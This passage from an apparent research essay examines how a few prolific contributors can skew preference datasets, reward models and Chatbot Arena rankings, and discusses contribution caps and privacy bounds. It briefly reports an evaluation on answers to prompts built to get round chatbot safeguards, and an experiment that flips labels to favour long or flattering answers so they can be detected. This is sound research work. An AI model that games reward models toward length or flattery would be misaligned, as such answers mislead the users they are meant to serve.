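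*CoArena* (2026), a design for a platform that compares AI agents, gives the equivalent formula for scores from a Bradley–Terry model. For each judge, it adds up the differences between that judge's votes and the model's predictions, then measures how much these totals vary between judges. It publishes an interval only if there are more judges than scores to estimate, so in its worked example with five agents, 211 votes from three judges would get no interval. That is a sensible minimum, but it ignores how many votes each judge casts, so a dataset of 1,000 people in which ten supply half of the labels would pass easily.

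Clustering corrects the margin of error but does not change the estimate. In the reversed example, the clustered standard error is about 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 54% to 66% for the share of labels favouring long answers. The per-person rate of 40% is well outside this interval. The interval measures how much the per-label average might vary with a different sample of contributors, and that average is a poor guide to what most people want if enthusiasts differ from everyone else.

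The interval may be too narrow even as a measure of chance error. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent quantities roughly follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such intervals for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The dataset has 19,900 labels, but its total depends mainly on ten people, so it is closer to a small sample than the label count suggests.

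### Arena's margins of error

Chatbot Arena's published method does not cluster votes by voter, as far as its descriptions up to 2025 show. Chiang and colleagues used "sandwich" standard errors, the same family as CoArena's, but added up the terms vote by vote. This protects the intervals if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the votes badly, but it doesn't account for similarity among one person's votes. They also checked by simulation that the intervals contained the true scores as often as they should. That check could not have revealed this problem, because they generated the votes from the Bradley–Terry scores alone, without simulating voters' individual tastes.

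Until July 2025 the live leaderboard calculated its intervals with the bootstrap, which draws many new datasets at random from the existing one and recalculates the scores each time. Arena then replaced it with a formula, after confirming that the two gave very similar intervals. Both methods treat votes as independent, so they should agree even if votes from the same person are correlated. When LMArena released its ranking software in December 2025, the introductory example loaded only the two models and the winner from the 2025 data, so the software couldn't use that data to cluster votes by voter.

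Resampling individual battles is common. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French chatbot arena Compar:IA, does this too. It also resamples whole weeks as a further check, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for clustering by user.

The data for a better calculation exist for one period. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), a paper on rigged votes, describes a public file of votes from August 2024 with 1,799,991 battles, each with a pseudonymous identifier for the voter. The conversation datasets released after 2023 lack such identifiers. Researchers could use them to cluster the errors by voter and to measure how votes were distributed among voters a year after the first release. The paper kept only the models, the winner, the time and a flag for anonymous battles.

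The 2023 release gives a rough idea of how much clustering might matter. The effective number of voters behind its 33,000 votes was at most about 2,100. With the same τ² and σ² as before, the standard error for a question that applies to every vote, such as how often the longer answer wins, would be nearly double the usual one, or larger. The effect on a single chatbot's score is probably smaller, because each person's votes are spread over many chatbots. The effect would be larger for chatbots with a distinctive style that regular voters like or dislike.

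Margins that are too narrow would make the ranking look more certain than it is. Arena reports a range of possible ranks for each model. The best rank in that range is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Arena treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap, so some models that it separates might be tied if it clustered the votes. Even a ranking that allows for margins of error can depend on a few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues repeated their search for influential votes using rankings based on bootstrap intervals, and removing 29 of 57,477 votes still changed which models came first.

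### Prolific people also choose the topics

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cautions that faults in Arena's scores need not carry over to reward models, because a reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, while Arena scores a chatbot across all prompts. A reward model can learn to prefer long answers to some questions and short answers to others. Whether this limits the influence of prolific contributors depends on which kinds of prompts they wrote.

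Suppose that 90% of the ten prolific people's labels concern programming, compared with 5% of everyone else's. The ten then supply 9,000 of the 9,495 programming labels, or 95%, and 10% of the labels on other topics. Overall, labelers prefer the long answer in 78% of programming comparisons and 44% of the others. A model flexible enough to distinguish the topics would score a long answer 1.26 points higher than a short one on programming questions and 0.25 points lower on other questions.

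For most topics this is an improvement on the single figure of +0.41, because the model has learned the prolific group's style mainly where they wrote. It is worse for programming, where the other 990 people also prefer short answers but their 495 labels have little effect. The top 1% share for the whole dataset, 50%, does not show that ten people set the standard for one subject almost alone.

Small topics are especially exposed to one contributor's taste. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, and the largest held about 1% of the prompts. Programming games in Python held 0.2%. At that rate, the topic would account for about 490 of the 243,329 votes in their data, so one enthusiast who cast 250 votes on it could supply half of its judgements with only 0.1% of all votes.

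The choice of topics can shift a leaderboard even if everyone has the same taste. When Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama 2, using another model as the judge, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on the Python game prompts but only 53% on film recommendations. If prolific visitors mostly asked about programming, they would raise GPT-4's overall score without judging any answer differently than others would. In the covariance formula, $\theta_i$ is a person's average over the prompts they submitted, so it includes this effect.

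An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that reward models learn different standards for different kinds of prompt. They used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which crowdworkers had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts also differed, since most in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models trained on both sets scored responses to each kind of prompt by the matching standard.

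The researchers then had a language model relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one applied. They tested the resulting reward models on 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness labels 4%, and one trained on both 25%. Two groups of contributors differ from two labelling standards, but the mechanism should be similar. A reward model can apply prolific contributors' taste to the questions they ask if those questions are recognisable, but has to blend it with other people's taste if everyone asks the same questions.

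### How training enlarges a small lean

Training a language model against the reward model can turn a slight preference into a near-constant habit. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model π₀, the language model that maximises the objective described earlier writes each answer with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so a difference in score multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. Take a prompt with one long and one short answer, which the starting model writes equally often, and let β be 0.1. With the per-label difference of +0.41, the fully trained model would write the long answer about 98% of the time. With the per-person difference of −0.39, it would do so about 2% of the time.

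Much smaller distortions grow in the same way. If the public were evenly divided and prolific contributors moved the rate from 50% to 52%, the score difference would be only 0.08, but the trained model would write the long answer 69% of the time. Without any penalty, the model would always write the long answer. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, and a larger β weakens the effect, but a two-point bias in the labels can still produce a much larger bias in the chatbot.

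Zhang and colleagues found that reward models may also overstate how settled a preference is. They trained Bradley–Terry models on datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, then tested them on new pairs. The models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even if the training data included every annotator's label instead of just the majority's choice. A language model trained against such scores would learn to give the answers that one side of a disagreement prefers.

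### Three answers and the Borda count

With two possible answers, a prolific group can reverse the result only by changing which one wins most of the labels. With three or more, it may not have to do this, because the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, which is their average probability of beating the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a case that amounts to three orders of preference:

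| Share of labels | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 10% | C, B, A |

A beats B in 60% of comparisons and beats C in 60%, so its average is 60%. B beats A in only 40% but beats C in 90%, for an average of 65%. C averages 25%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to either of the others. (The paper's own figures are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, because it also counts each answer's tie with itself.)

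Differences in activity can change which answer wins. Suppose that 75% of contributors hold the first order, and the rest are divided between the other two in the same ratio as in the table. If everyone labels equally often, A wins with 75% to B's 59%. If the people outside the first group each give twice as many labels as those in it, the shares of labels match those in the table and B wins, even though this more active quarter of contributors supplies fewer than half of the labels.

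The result also depends on which answers are available. Without C, A would beat B by 60% to 40%. B wins only because it does so well against C, which few people want. Volunteers wrote the replies on OpenAssistant, so prolific writers could affect how other people's answers ranked against each other by adding competing replies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda counts also reward strategic voting. If everyone in the 60% group pretended to like B less than C, B's average would fall to 35% and A would win. A contributor with thousands of labels has far more to gain from voting this way than one with three.

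### When concentration is harmless

Concentration can do little harm where people's tastes hardly differ. In the example dataset, if tastes had a standard deviation of two points instead of 20, even a perfect correlation between activity and taste would move the average by only 10 points, though that may still reverse a close result. Tastes are most likely to be similar on tasks with a right answer, such as choosing between a correct and an incorrect calculation.

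Where people differ, activity must be unrelated to taste, and the effective number of contributors must be large enough for chance differences to balance out. With a standard deviation of 20 points between people, a margin of error of one point requires an effective number of about 1,500. For a reward model, both conditions must hold within each topic as well as overall, which is much harder to meet.

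Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on different people's pooled labels ranks answers by their average value to those people, provided that individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same random pattern for every answer. But this average weights each person by activity, so even when the theorem holds, the reward model can learn the ranking that suits prolific contributors.

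A company might also have reason to prefer the per-label average. If it wants to satisfy users in as many conversations as possible, rather than satisfy as many people as possible, it should give more weight to those who use its chatbot most. The per-label average already does this if the heaviest users also label the most. This argument is fairly plausible for a site like Arena, where people vote during their own conversations, though heavy users of Arena may not be heavy users of any particular company's product. It is weaker for OpenAssistant, whose volunteers ranked replies to other people's questions.

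Counting each person once also doesn't settle what is best for people on average, because a choice doesn't show how much someone cares. Suppose that 60% of people favour long answers by two points on the Bradley–Terry scale and 40% favour short ones by four. Long answers win 54% of comparisons, but the average preference is 0.4 points in favour of short ones. Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that one comparison per person cannot reveal the average strength of preference, however many people take part. Several comparisons from each person can reveal it, because someone with a strong preference chooses more consistently.

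Repeat contributors could therefore provide information that a crowd of one-time voters can't. But Aiyer and Shao's method requires each contributor to compare the same two models several times on the same task, and prolific volunteers usually move on to a new prompt or a new pair of models.

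## Whether prolific contributors judge differently, and whether models learn their habits

Unequal participation biases a reward model mainly when contributors' preferences correlate with how much they contribute, and researchers have hardly studied whether this happens. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies with other aims. The evidence on whether models learn individual contributors' habits is somewhat better.

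### Frequent raters choose different things to rate

In a 2009 study of the rating sites IMDb, Amazon and BookCrossing, Kostakos compared frequent and occasional voters. The most frequent 5% of voters on BookCrossing mostly rated books that few other people had rated, while people who voted only once tended to choose popular ones.

This result comes only from the BookCrossing data, because the IMDb data did not identify users and Kostakos gives no equivalent breakdown for Amazon. It also concerns which books people rated, not how they rated them. Kostakos plotted the average rating of each book that frequent voters had chosen, but those averages include everyone's votes. The plots would look the same even if frequent and occasional voters agreed about every book they had both read. The direction of the result is also unclear, since Kostakos describes the obscure books as low-rated in the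 abstract but says in the discussion that their ratings were both high and low.

Choosing a prompt in preference data corresponds to choosing a book on BookCrossing. If the BookCrossing pattern holds for prompts, prolific contributors will supply many of the labels on unusual subjects, which one person's taste can influence most.

### Heavy voters on Chatbot Arena are slightly harder to please

The best evidence about AI answers comes from the August 2024 log of Chatbot Arena votes, which identifies each voter by a code derived from their network address. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses this log to test whether people became stricter over time about chatbots that had not changed. Its main sample has 1,260,967 votes from 398,059 codes. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of these votes, about 70 each, while everyone else averaged two or three. In the 2023 release, the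 top 1% cast between 14% and 26% of the votes, so concentration may not have changed much.

As a check, the paper recalculates its results without the most active 1% of voters. The share of votes that reject both answers as bad falls from 17.1% to 16.7%. This implies that the heavy voters rejected both answers about 18.5% of the time, nearly two points more often than everyone else. If they had cast half of the votes instead of 22%, the same difference would have raised the overall rate by about one point.

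Heavy voters may simply have asked harder questions or seen weaker chatbots. Another comparison in the paper partly deals with this by holding the month and the pair of chatbots fixed. Among votes from people who had already voted at least ten times, the share rejecting both answers was 2.56 percentage points higher. This is close to the cruder estimate, so heavy voters are probably a little stricter.

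Prolific voters may not have started out stricter. Among voters active in the log for at least a month, each person's rejection rate rose by an average of 1.90 points a month. Adjusting for how many votes each person had already cast reduces this to 1.50 points, so practice on the site may explain some of the increase, but not most of it. Newcomers who joined in later months were also stricter, even on their first vote. The paper's explanation is that people's standards rose as chatbots in general improved.

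Rejecting both answers is a sign of strictness, but it doesn't show which answer a voter prefers, so the vote can't serve as an ordinary preference label. The paper doesn't compare which answers heavy and light voters preferred. The log records the length of both answers alongside the voter's code, so researchers could calculate how often each person chose the longer answer and see whether that rate rises with activity, without training a model.

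A comparison of heavy and occasional voters would have to separate taste from attention. *Users as Annotators* (2025), a paper on learning from the votes of ordinary users, assumes that attentive people favour the stronger of two models more often, while casual ones may be equally likely to choose either. If occasional voters are more often casual, their choices will be closer to 50–50 on everything, including response length. Heavy voters would then appear to have stronger tastes, even if both groups liked the same things when they read carefully.

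### A result that seems to show weighting hardly matters

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much people contradicted themselves, averaging the results by case and then by annotator. The two averages differed by less than one point in each category, so prolific annotators may contradict themselves about as much as everyone else. The averages don't measure whether they like the same things.

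Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers. They found 44 cases in which one annotator gave the same answer from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by probable cause. In the largest category, with 25 cases, the content gave people no plausible reason for a firm preference. For example, one annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

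The average gap between scores in that category was 36.5 points when every case counted equally and 36.8 when every annotator did. Across all 44 cases the average changed more, falling from 34.96 points when cases counted equally to 33.17 when annotators did. Counting cases equally gives more weight to annotators with several cases, so across the full set they must have had somewhat larger gaps than those with one.

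This result may not apply to volunteer projects. An annotator can be as consistent as everyone else and still have unusual tastes. With only 44 cases, nobody can be as prolific as a heavy Arena voter. Volunteers also choose how much to contribute, and whatever brings enthusiasts back, such as a job in programming, may affect what they like in an answer. By contrast, how often an annotator happened to rescore an identical answer has no obvious connection with taste.

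The paper's other dataset, PluriHarms, shows that annotators' habits can be associated with large differences in judgement. Its annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether how active annotators are is similarly related to their judgements, but a project can't rule that out just by checking its contributors' backgrounds.

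### Models can recognise prolific writers

The most thorough study of models learning from individual contributors concerns people who wrote text. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets that crowdworkers wrote to train and test language models. OpenBookQA contains multiple-choice science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote others that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to classify each one.

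A few people wrote much of each dataset, though MNLI was considerably less concentrated than the other two:

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share from the top five writers | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without writer IDs | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with writer IDs | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |

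Geva and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on each of three datasets, with and without a code identifying who wrote each example. The code raised accuracy on all three, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance. Knowing who wrote a science question should help answer it only if writers have habits that give away the answer, such as making the correct option longer than the others.

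A model without the code could still benefit from these habits if it recognised the writer from the text. To test this, Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify each dataset's five most productive writers. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines how many of a writer's examples the model finds with how often its attributions are right. A perfect score is 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, and 0.8 for the top OpenBookQA writer, who produced 24% of the examples. On MNLI, every score was below 0.5. In general, BERT recognised writers more easily the more they had written.

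Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples from groups of five infrequent writers whose work was excluded from the training data, and compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups. This resembles the concern about volunteer data, since a model trained mostly on prolific writers' work did worse on that of occasional writers. On the other datasets, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups, by up to roughly 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA results also varied so much between training runs that individual drops mean little.

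The unseen writers might just have written harder questions, so Geva and colleagues ran another test. They held out one of the top five writers at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size the same. If the questions were simply hard, adding a few of them to the training data should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for each of these writers, so BERT was evidently learning their habits.

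On MNLI, the extra examples hardly helped. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because MNLI is less skewed and much larger. Three datasets aren't enough to tell which factor matters more, and the answer is important for volunteer projects, which can grow very large while remaining very unequal.

These findings may not apply directly to reward models. BERT is far smaller than current language models, which may depend less on such shortcuts. In addition, the crowdworkers wrote the questions and decided the correct answers, so their writing could contain clues to the label, while someone who only ranks other people's text leaves no such clues in it.

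Many volunteers do write, however, including Chatbot Arena voters, who write their own prompts. A reward model could learn to recognise a prolific user's prompts by their phrasing or subject, and then predict that user's preferences. A random test set would include other prompts from the same user, so the model would appear more accurate than it would be for new people. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people in the training and test sets, which would expose this problem.

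### Judges have recognisable habits too

In Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 work on InstructGPT at OpenAI, the reward models' accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on labelers absent from the training data. This suggests that reward models depend much less on individual judges. But the labelers were similar people, whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with its researchers.

Annotators are easier to tell apart when they have more freedom to disagree. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used eight datasets in which people had labelled the same texts differently. The researchers gave the model a learned numerical profile of each annotator, or a summary of the labels that annotator had given elsewhere. One or both improved predictions on six of the eight datasets.

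In one dataset that closely resembles preference data, 1,059 people compared pairs of short texts and chose the funnier one or called a tie. With one of the six language models that Deng and colleagues tried, adding a profile of the annotator raised accuracy from 54.3% to 58.2%. The gain is modest, but it shows that people's tastes in humour are stable enough for a model to learn something about them.

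Simply adding a judge's ID to the text made predictions worse, although it had helped in experiments by Geva and colleagues. Deng and colleagues conclude that models need a more sophisticated way to use a judge's identity. An ordinary reward model doesn't receive the judge's identity, so it can't learn each judge's tastes separately unless the prompts reveal who the judges are.

Recent work suggests that a person's judging habits are much easier to detect across many judgements than in one. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences were related and explained each decision in writing. After reducing the influence of the sentences, they trained a classifier to identify the annotator. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single judgement, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the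 average of 50 judgements by the same person.

Much of that signal probably comes from the written explanations, which preference labels don't have, but the same principle applies to choices alone. Suppose one person prefers the longer answer 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. A single choice reveals little about which of them made it. Over 50 choices, the first would pick the longer answer about 40 times and the second about 20, and chance would typically shift each count by only about three. The pattern is therefore clear in a prolific contributor's labels but barely visible in those of someone who gave only two.

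That consistency can make training easier. *PrefMoE* (2026), a study of reward models for simulated control tasks, increased the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Three existing methods performed worse with more annotators, which the paper attributes to annotators' conflicting criteria. Its own method, which lets different parts of the model specialise in different preferences, was almost unaffected.

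A developer who saw only the overall scores might conclude that a smaller group of annotators was better. That conclusion makes some sense for control tasks, which have a definite goal, but for chatbots, a model that learns ten people's preferences very accurately may still be a poor guide to what everyone else wants.

### Tracing a reward model's errors to particular labels

Another way to study the problem is to start from a trained reward model and ask which labels caused its mistakes. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical method that estimates what would happen if one label counted slightly more. For label i, the influence is

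$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on label i, which gives the direction that label pushes the model's parameters. $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves, and $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on a separate set of trusted labels. A positive result means giving label i more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

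Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data and reversed 6.56% of the labels so that they favoured the longer answer. Their method used a trusted set of comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. It found the altered labels better than the alternatives they tried, including asking GPT-4o to spot them. It also worked for labels they had changed to favour flattering answers. When they applied it to the original data, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong.

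This research traces errors to labels, not to people. In one experiment, Min and colleagues used the method to help a non-expert judge imitate an expert, but both judges were simulated. Where a dataset identifies its contributors, developers could add up the influence of everything each person supplied:

$$I_{\text{person}} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{person's labels}} I_i$$

This would give a rough ranking of contributors by their effect on the reward model. The method describes very small changes in weight, so the sum could be a poor estimate of the effect of deleting 1,000 labels at once. How to interpret the sum also depends on who supplied the trusted set. A positive total would suggest that a contributor makes the model worse at predicting what a typical person prefers if the set has one label from each of several thousand people, but would show only that the contributor disagrees with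 the experts if a few experts supplied the labels.

### Different people's feedback produces different models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how changing who gives feedback affects a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. They then fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from different social groups, using the same number of ratings from each group in a comparison. The results differed by between 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points, depending on the groups.

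Every participant rated exactly five answers, so the study can't show whether prolific contributors have more influence or different tastes. But it shows that real differences between groups of raters can persist through fine-tuning and affect a model's behaviour. The study also used equal sample sizes. Otherwise, a model trained on one group's feedback might have behaved differently just because that group had supplied more of it.

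### The missing experiment

Researchers don't appear to have published any experiment that trains reward models on the same volunteer data with and without its most active contributors. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* comes closest, but it recalculates vote statistics and doesn't train a reward model, which would require prompts and answers that its log doesn't contain.

Few datasets have everything that such an experiment needs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that public preference data don't reliably identify the rater. Researchers could use OpenAssistant's files to remove the replies of the most prolific writers, but not the judgements of the most prolific rankers. Arena's later releases of conversations don't identify voters.

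Chatbot Arena's 2023 release does contain conversations, votes and user codes. It is small by current standards, with 33,000 votes, but 42 people cast about 13% of them. An experiment could go as follows:

1. Set aside 3,000 of the less active voters, with all their votes, and keep one vote from each as a test set in which everyone counts equally.
2. Train one reward model on the remaining votes without those of the 42 heavy voters.
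3. Train another after removing the same number of votes, about 4,300, from randomly chosen light voters instead.
4. Repeat the training many times with different random starting points, and compare the two kinds of model.

The third step needs the control because any reward model may get worse when trained on 4,300 fewer votes. Comparing the reduced dataset with the full one would not show whether a change came from having less data or from removing particular people's votes. Both reduced datasets would have about 22,000 votes and, ideally, a similar mix of topics, languages, chatbots and dates, since heavy voters may differ from others in all of these.

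If the model trained without heavy voters predicted the test votes better, the heavy voters' labels would have been pulling the other model away from typical preferences. If it did worse, their labels were more useful than the same number from other people, perhaps because heavy voters paid closer attention. Equal accuracy would be harder to interpret. In the 2024 log, about 64% of votes chose a winner, so 3,000 people would supply about 1,900 usable test votes. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of these, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points, so the experiment would probably miss an effect of less than one point.

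A reward model's scores can also change enough to affect a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model's accuracy. Suppose that heavy voters raise the share of labels favouring long answers from 40% to 45%. A reward model that considered only length would score the short answer higher in both cases, so its accuracy would be the same, but the score difference would shrink from 0.41 to 0.20. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, a fully trained chatbot that initially wrote both answers equally often would write the long one about 2% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. Researchers should therefore compare the scores directly on pairs that differ in length, tone or formatting, and preferably also train a chatbot against each reward model.

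Each Arena conversation has only one judge, so even a clear effect wouldn't show whether heavy voters judge differently or just ask different questions. To find out, researchers could use saved conversations from both heavy and light voters and ask members of both groups to judge all of them. Any difference between the reward models would come from the prompts if the groups agreed, and at least partly from taste or attention if they disagreed.

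Researchers could first study whether prolific annotators judge differently in MultiPref, a paid dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to test a method for training reward models. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers with four judgements each. It identifies all 227 annotators, who gave an average of about 184 judgements, and records how long each judgement took. Researchers could therefore compare more and less active annotators on the same pairs without collecting new labels, and check whether differences persist among people who took similar care. The result wouldn't settle how volunteers behave, since they choose their own workload for different reasons.

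## Limiting how much one person can contribute

A project can reduce the influence of its prolific contributors' tastes without first finding out whether those tastes are unusual. The simplest way is a contribution cap, a limit on how many labels the project accepts or uses from one person. The project can apply the cap during collection, by setting a quota on each person's total or a daily limit. It can instead accept every label and train on only a random subset of each prolific person's labels.

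A daily limit, like the one Chatbot Arena placed on IP addresses, slows enthusiasts down but lets their totals keep growing. A quota caps each person's total, but developers never collect the labels beyond it, so they can't add them if they later want a higher limit. A quota also keeps only each person's earliest labels, so on Chatbot Arena it would have missed the stricter votes that regular voters cast later.

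Developers who cap contributions at training can try several limits and draw a new subset for each run. However, each judgement then needs a code showing who made it, whereas a quota needs only a running count for each person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that limiting contributions conflicts with data minimisation, because the project must keep identifiers that it could otherwise delete.

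A cap applied during training is also harder to enforce when several people shape one comparison. An OpenAssistant comparison could involve a prompt writer, two reply writers and three rankers. The project's own developers could go through the comparisons in random order and keep each one only if everyone involved was still under the limit.

### Caps of different sizes

In the running example, ten people give 1,000 labels each and prefer the longer answer 80% of the time, while 990 people give ten labels each and prefer it 40% of the time. The table shows what different caps would do:

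| Cap per person | Labels kept | Share favouring long answers | Effective number | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,900 | 60% | 39 | 3.2 |
| 330 | 13,200 | 50% | 147 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10,900 | 44% | 597 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000 | 1.5 |

A cap of 100 labels per person removes 9,000 labels, all from the ten prolific people, and restores the light contributors' preference for short answers. Any other cap below 330 also restores that preference. If each prolific person keeps c labels, long answers win 8c + 3,960 of the 10c + 9,900 labels, which is more than half only when c is above 330.

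With the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, a cap of 100 would make a fully trained chatbot write the long answer about 7% of the time, down from about 98%.

A cap that works overall can still be too loose for one topic. Suppose again that 90% of the prolific people's labels concern programming, compared with 5% of everyone else's. After a random cap of 100, the ten people would still supply 900 of the 1,395 programming labels, and 66% of all the programming labels would favour long answers. To reverse the result for programming, the developers would have to keep no more than 16 programming labels from each person. It therefore makes sense to cap each person's labels within each topic as well as in total.

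### Why fewer labels can give a better estimate

The standard errors in the table come from the earlier variance formula, where τ² is the variance of taste between people (0.04 here) and σ² is the variance of one person's labels (0.20). They measure only chance error and assume that activity is unrelated to taste. Discarding labels increases the error from individual labels, but spreading the remaining labels more evenly across people reduces the error from differences between people. In the example, the reduction is much larger than the increase until the cap falls to about 10. Below that, the cap also discards light contributors' labels, and the effective number can't rise further because everyone already counts equally.

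We can also calculate when one more label from a person makes the estimate less precise. Differentiating the variance with respect to person i's count, $n_i$, gives the condition

$$n_i > \frac{\sum_j n_j^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2}$$

The first term on the right is the contributor's label count, averaged over all labels. It is about 507 in the uncapped example. The second term is 2.5, so each additional label from someone who has already given 1,000 does harm. Lowering the cap until an additional label from someone at the cap no longer does harm gives a best cap of about 12, though any cap from 10 to 20 works almost equally well.

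If people's tastes hardly differ, τ² is close to zero, the second term becomes very large, and nearly every label helps. In the example, a cap of 100 would make the estimate less precise if the standard deviation of tastes were below about two percentage points, rather than the example's 20. Tastes may differ this little in projects with clear right answers, so a cap could discard useful data.

A cap also can't help much when there are very few people. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which 18 participants made 42,235 comparisons of images. The effective number can't exceed 18. With the same τ² and σ² as before, the standard error would be at least 4.7 points. Keeping only 100 comparisons from each person would raise it to just 4.8, so most of the comparisons add little to an estimate of what the wider public prefers. Recruiting more people would improve the estimate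 far more than a cap would.

### Choosing a cap when privacy is the aim

Much of the theory of caps comes from research on differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data hardly changes the result. Developers provide this guarantee by adding enough random noise to hide the effect of the largest contributor. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019) show in *Bounding User Contributions* that a tighter cap requires less noise but introduces bias.

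Their simplest case is publishing a total. Let $x_i$ be person i's contribution, T the cap, and ε the privacy setting, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The expected error is at most

$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon} + \sum_i \max(0,\; x_i - T)$$

The first term is the noise, and the second is the amount the cap cuts off. Raising the cap by one adds 1/ε to the noise but recovers one unit from each person still above it. The best cap therefore leaves about 1/ε people above it.

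If the example project wanted to publish its total number of labels, the best cap would be 1,000 labels per person at ε = 1, which excludes no one's labels, and 10 at ε = 0.05. The usual rule of thumb is to set the cap at the median contribution, but this ignores ε. Amin and colleagues tested it on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people and found that neither the median nor the 95th percentile worked well as a cap at every value of ε.

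For training a model, they keep the first c examples from each person and derive a limit on the resulting error. It has three parts: bias, the sampling error from having fewer examples, and privacy noise. The bias depends on

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\min(n_i, c)}{N_c} - \frac{n_i}{N}\right) L_i$$

where N is the original number of examples, $N_c$ is the number kept and $L_i$ is the model's average error on data from person i. The bracket is the change in that person's share of the data. If the model's error is the same for everyone, the changes cancel out and the cap causes no bias. In simulations with heavy-tailed participation, the best cap affected only two to eight people.

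*Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) extends this work to methods that limit the number of contributions, their values or both. It finds the method with the smallest worst-case error. Preference labels usually take only two values, so limiting how many labels each person contributes matters more than limiting the labels' values.

Without privacy noise, the other two parts of the error are smallest when there is no cap, so the theory, taken literally, implies using all the data. This is because Amin and colleagues measure bias against the data as people happened to contribute it, so someone who supplied 5% of the examples should have 5% of the influence. They also treat each example as a new draw from a fixed mix of people, so they don't count the gain in precision from relying less on a few contributors.

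A project that wants everyone to count equally can still use the bias formula by replacing the original share $n_i/N$ with an equal share for each person. In the example, a cap of 100 moves the rate 16 points away from the per-label average but narrows its gap from the per-person average from 20 points to about three. Whether the cap adds or reduces bias therefore depends on which average the project wants to estimate. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a thesis on privacy methods, also notes that the average of per-user averages can be completely different from the average of all values. The thesis reports little sign of this in practical applications, but those applications weren't preference datasets.

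### Quotas in real datasets

Several preference datasets have quotas, but usually for reasons other than participation inequality. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 paid participants to hold six conversations each with chatbots: two about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. The quota was meant to make the prompts more varied, but it also kept workloads similar. Participants held 8,011 conversations, an average of 5.3 each.

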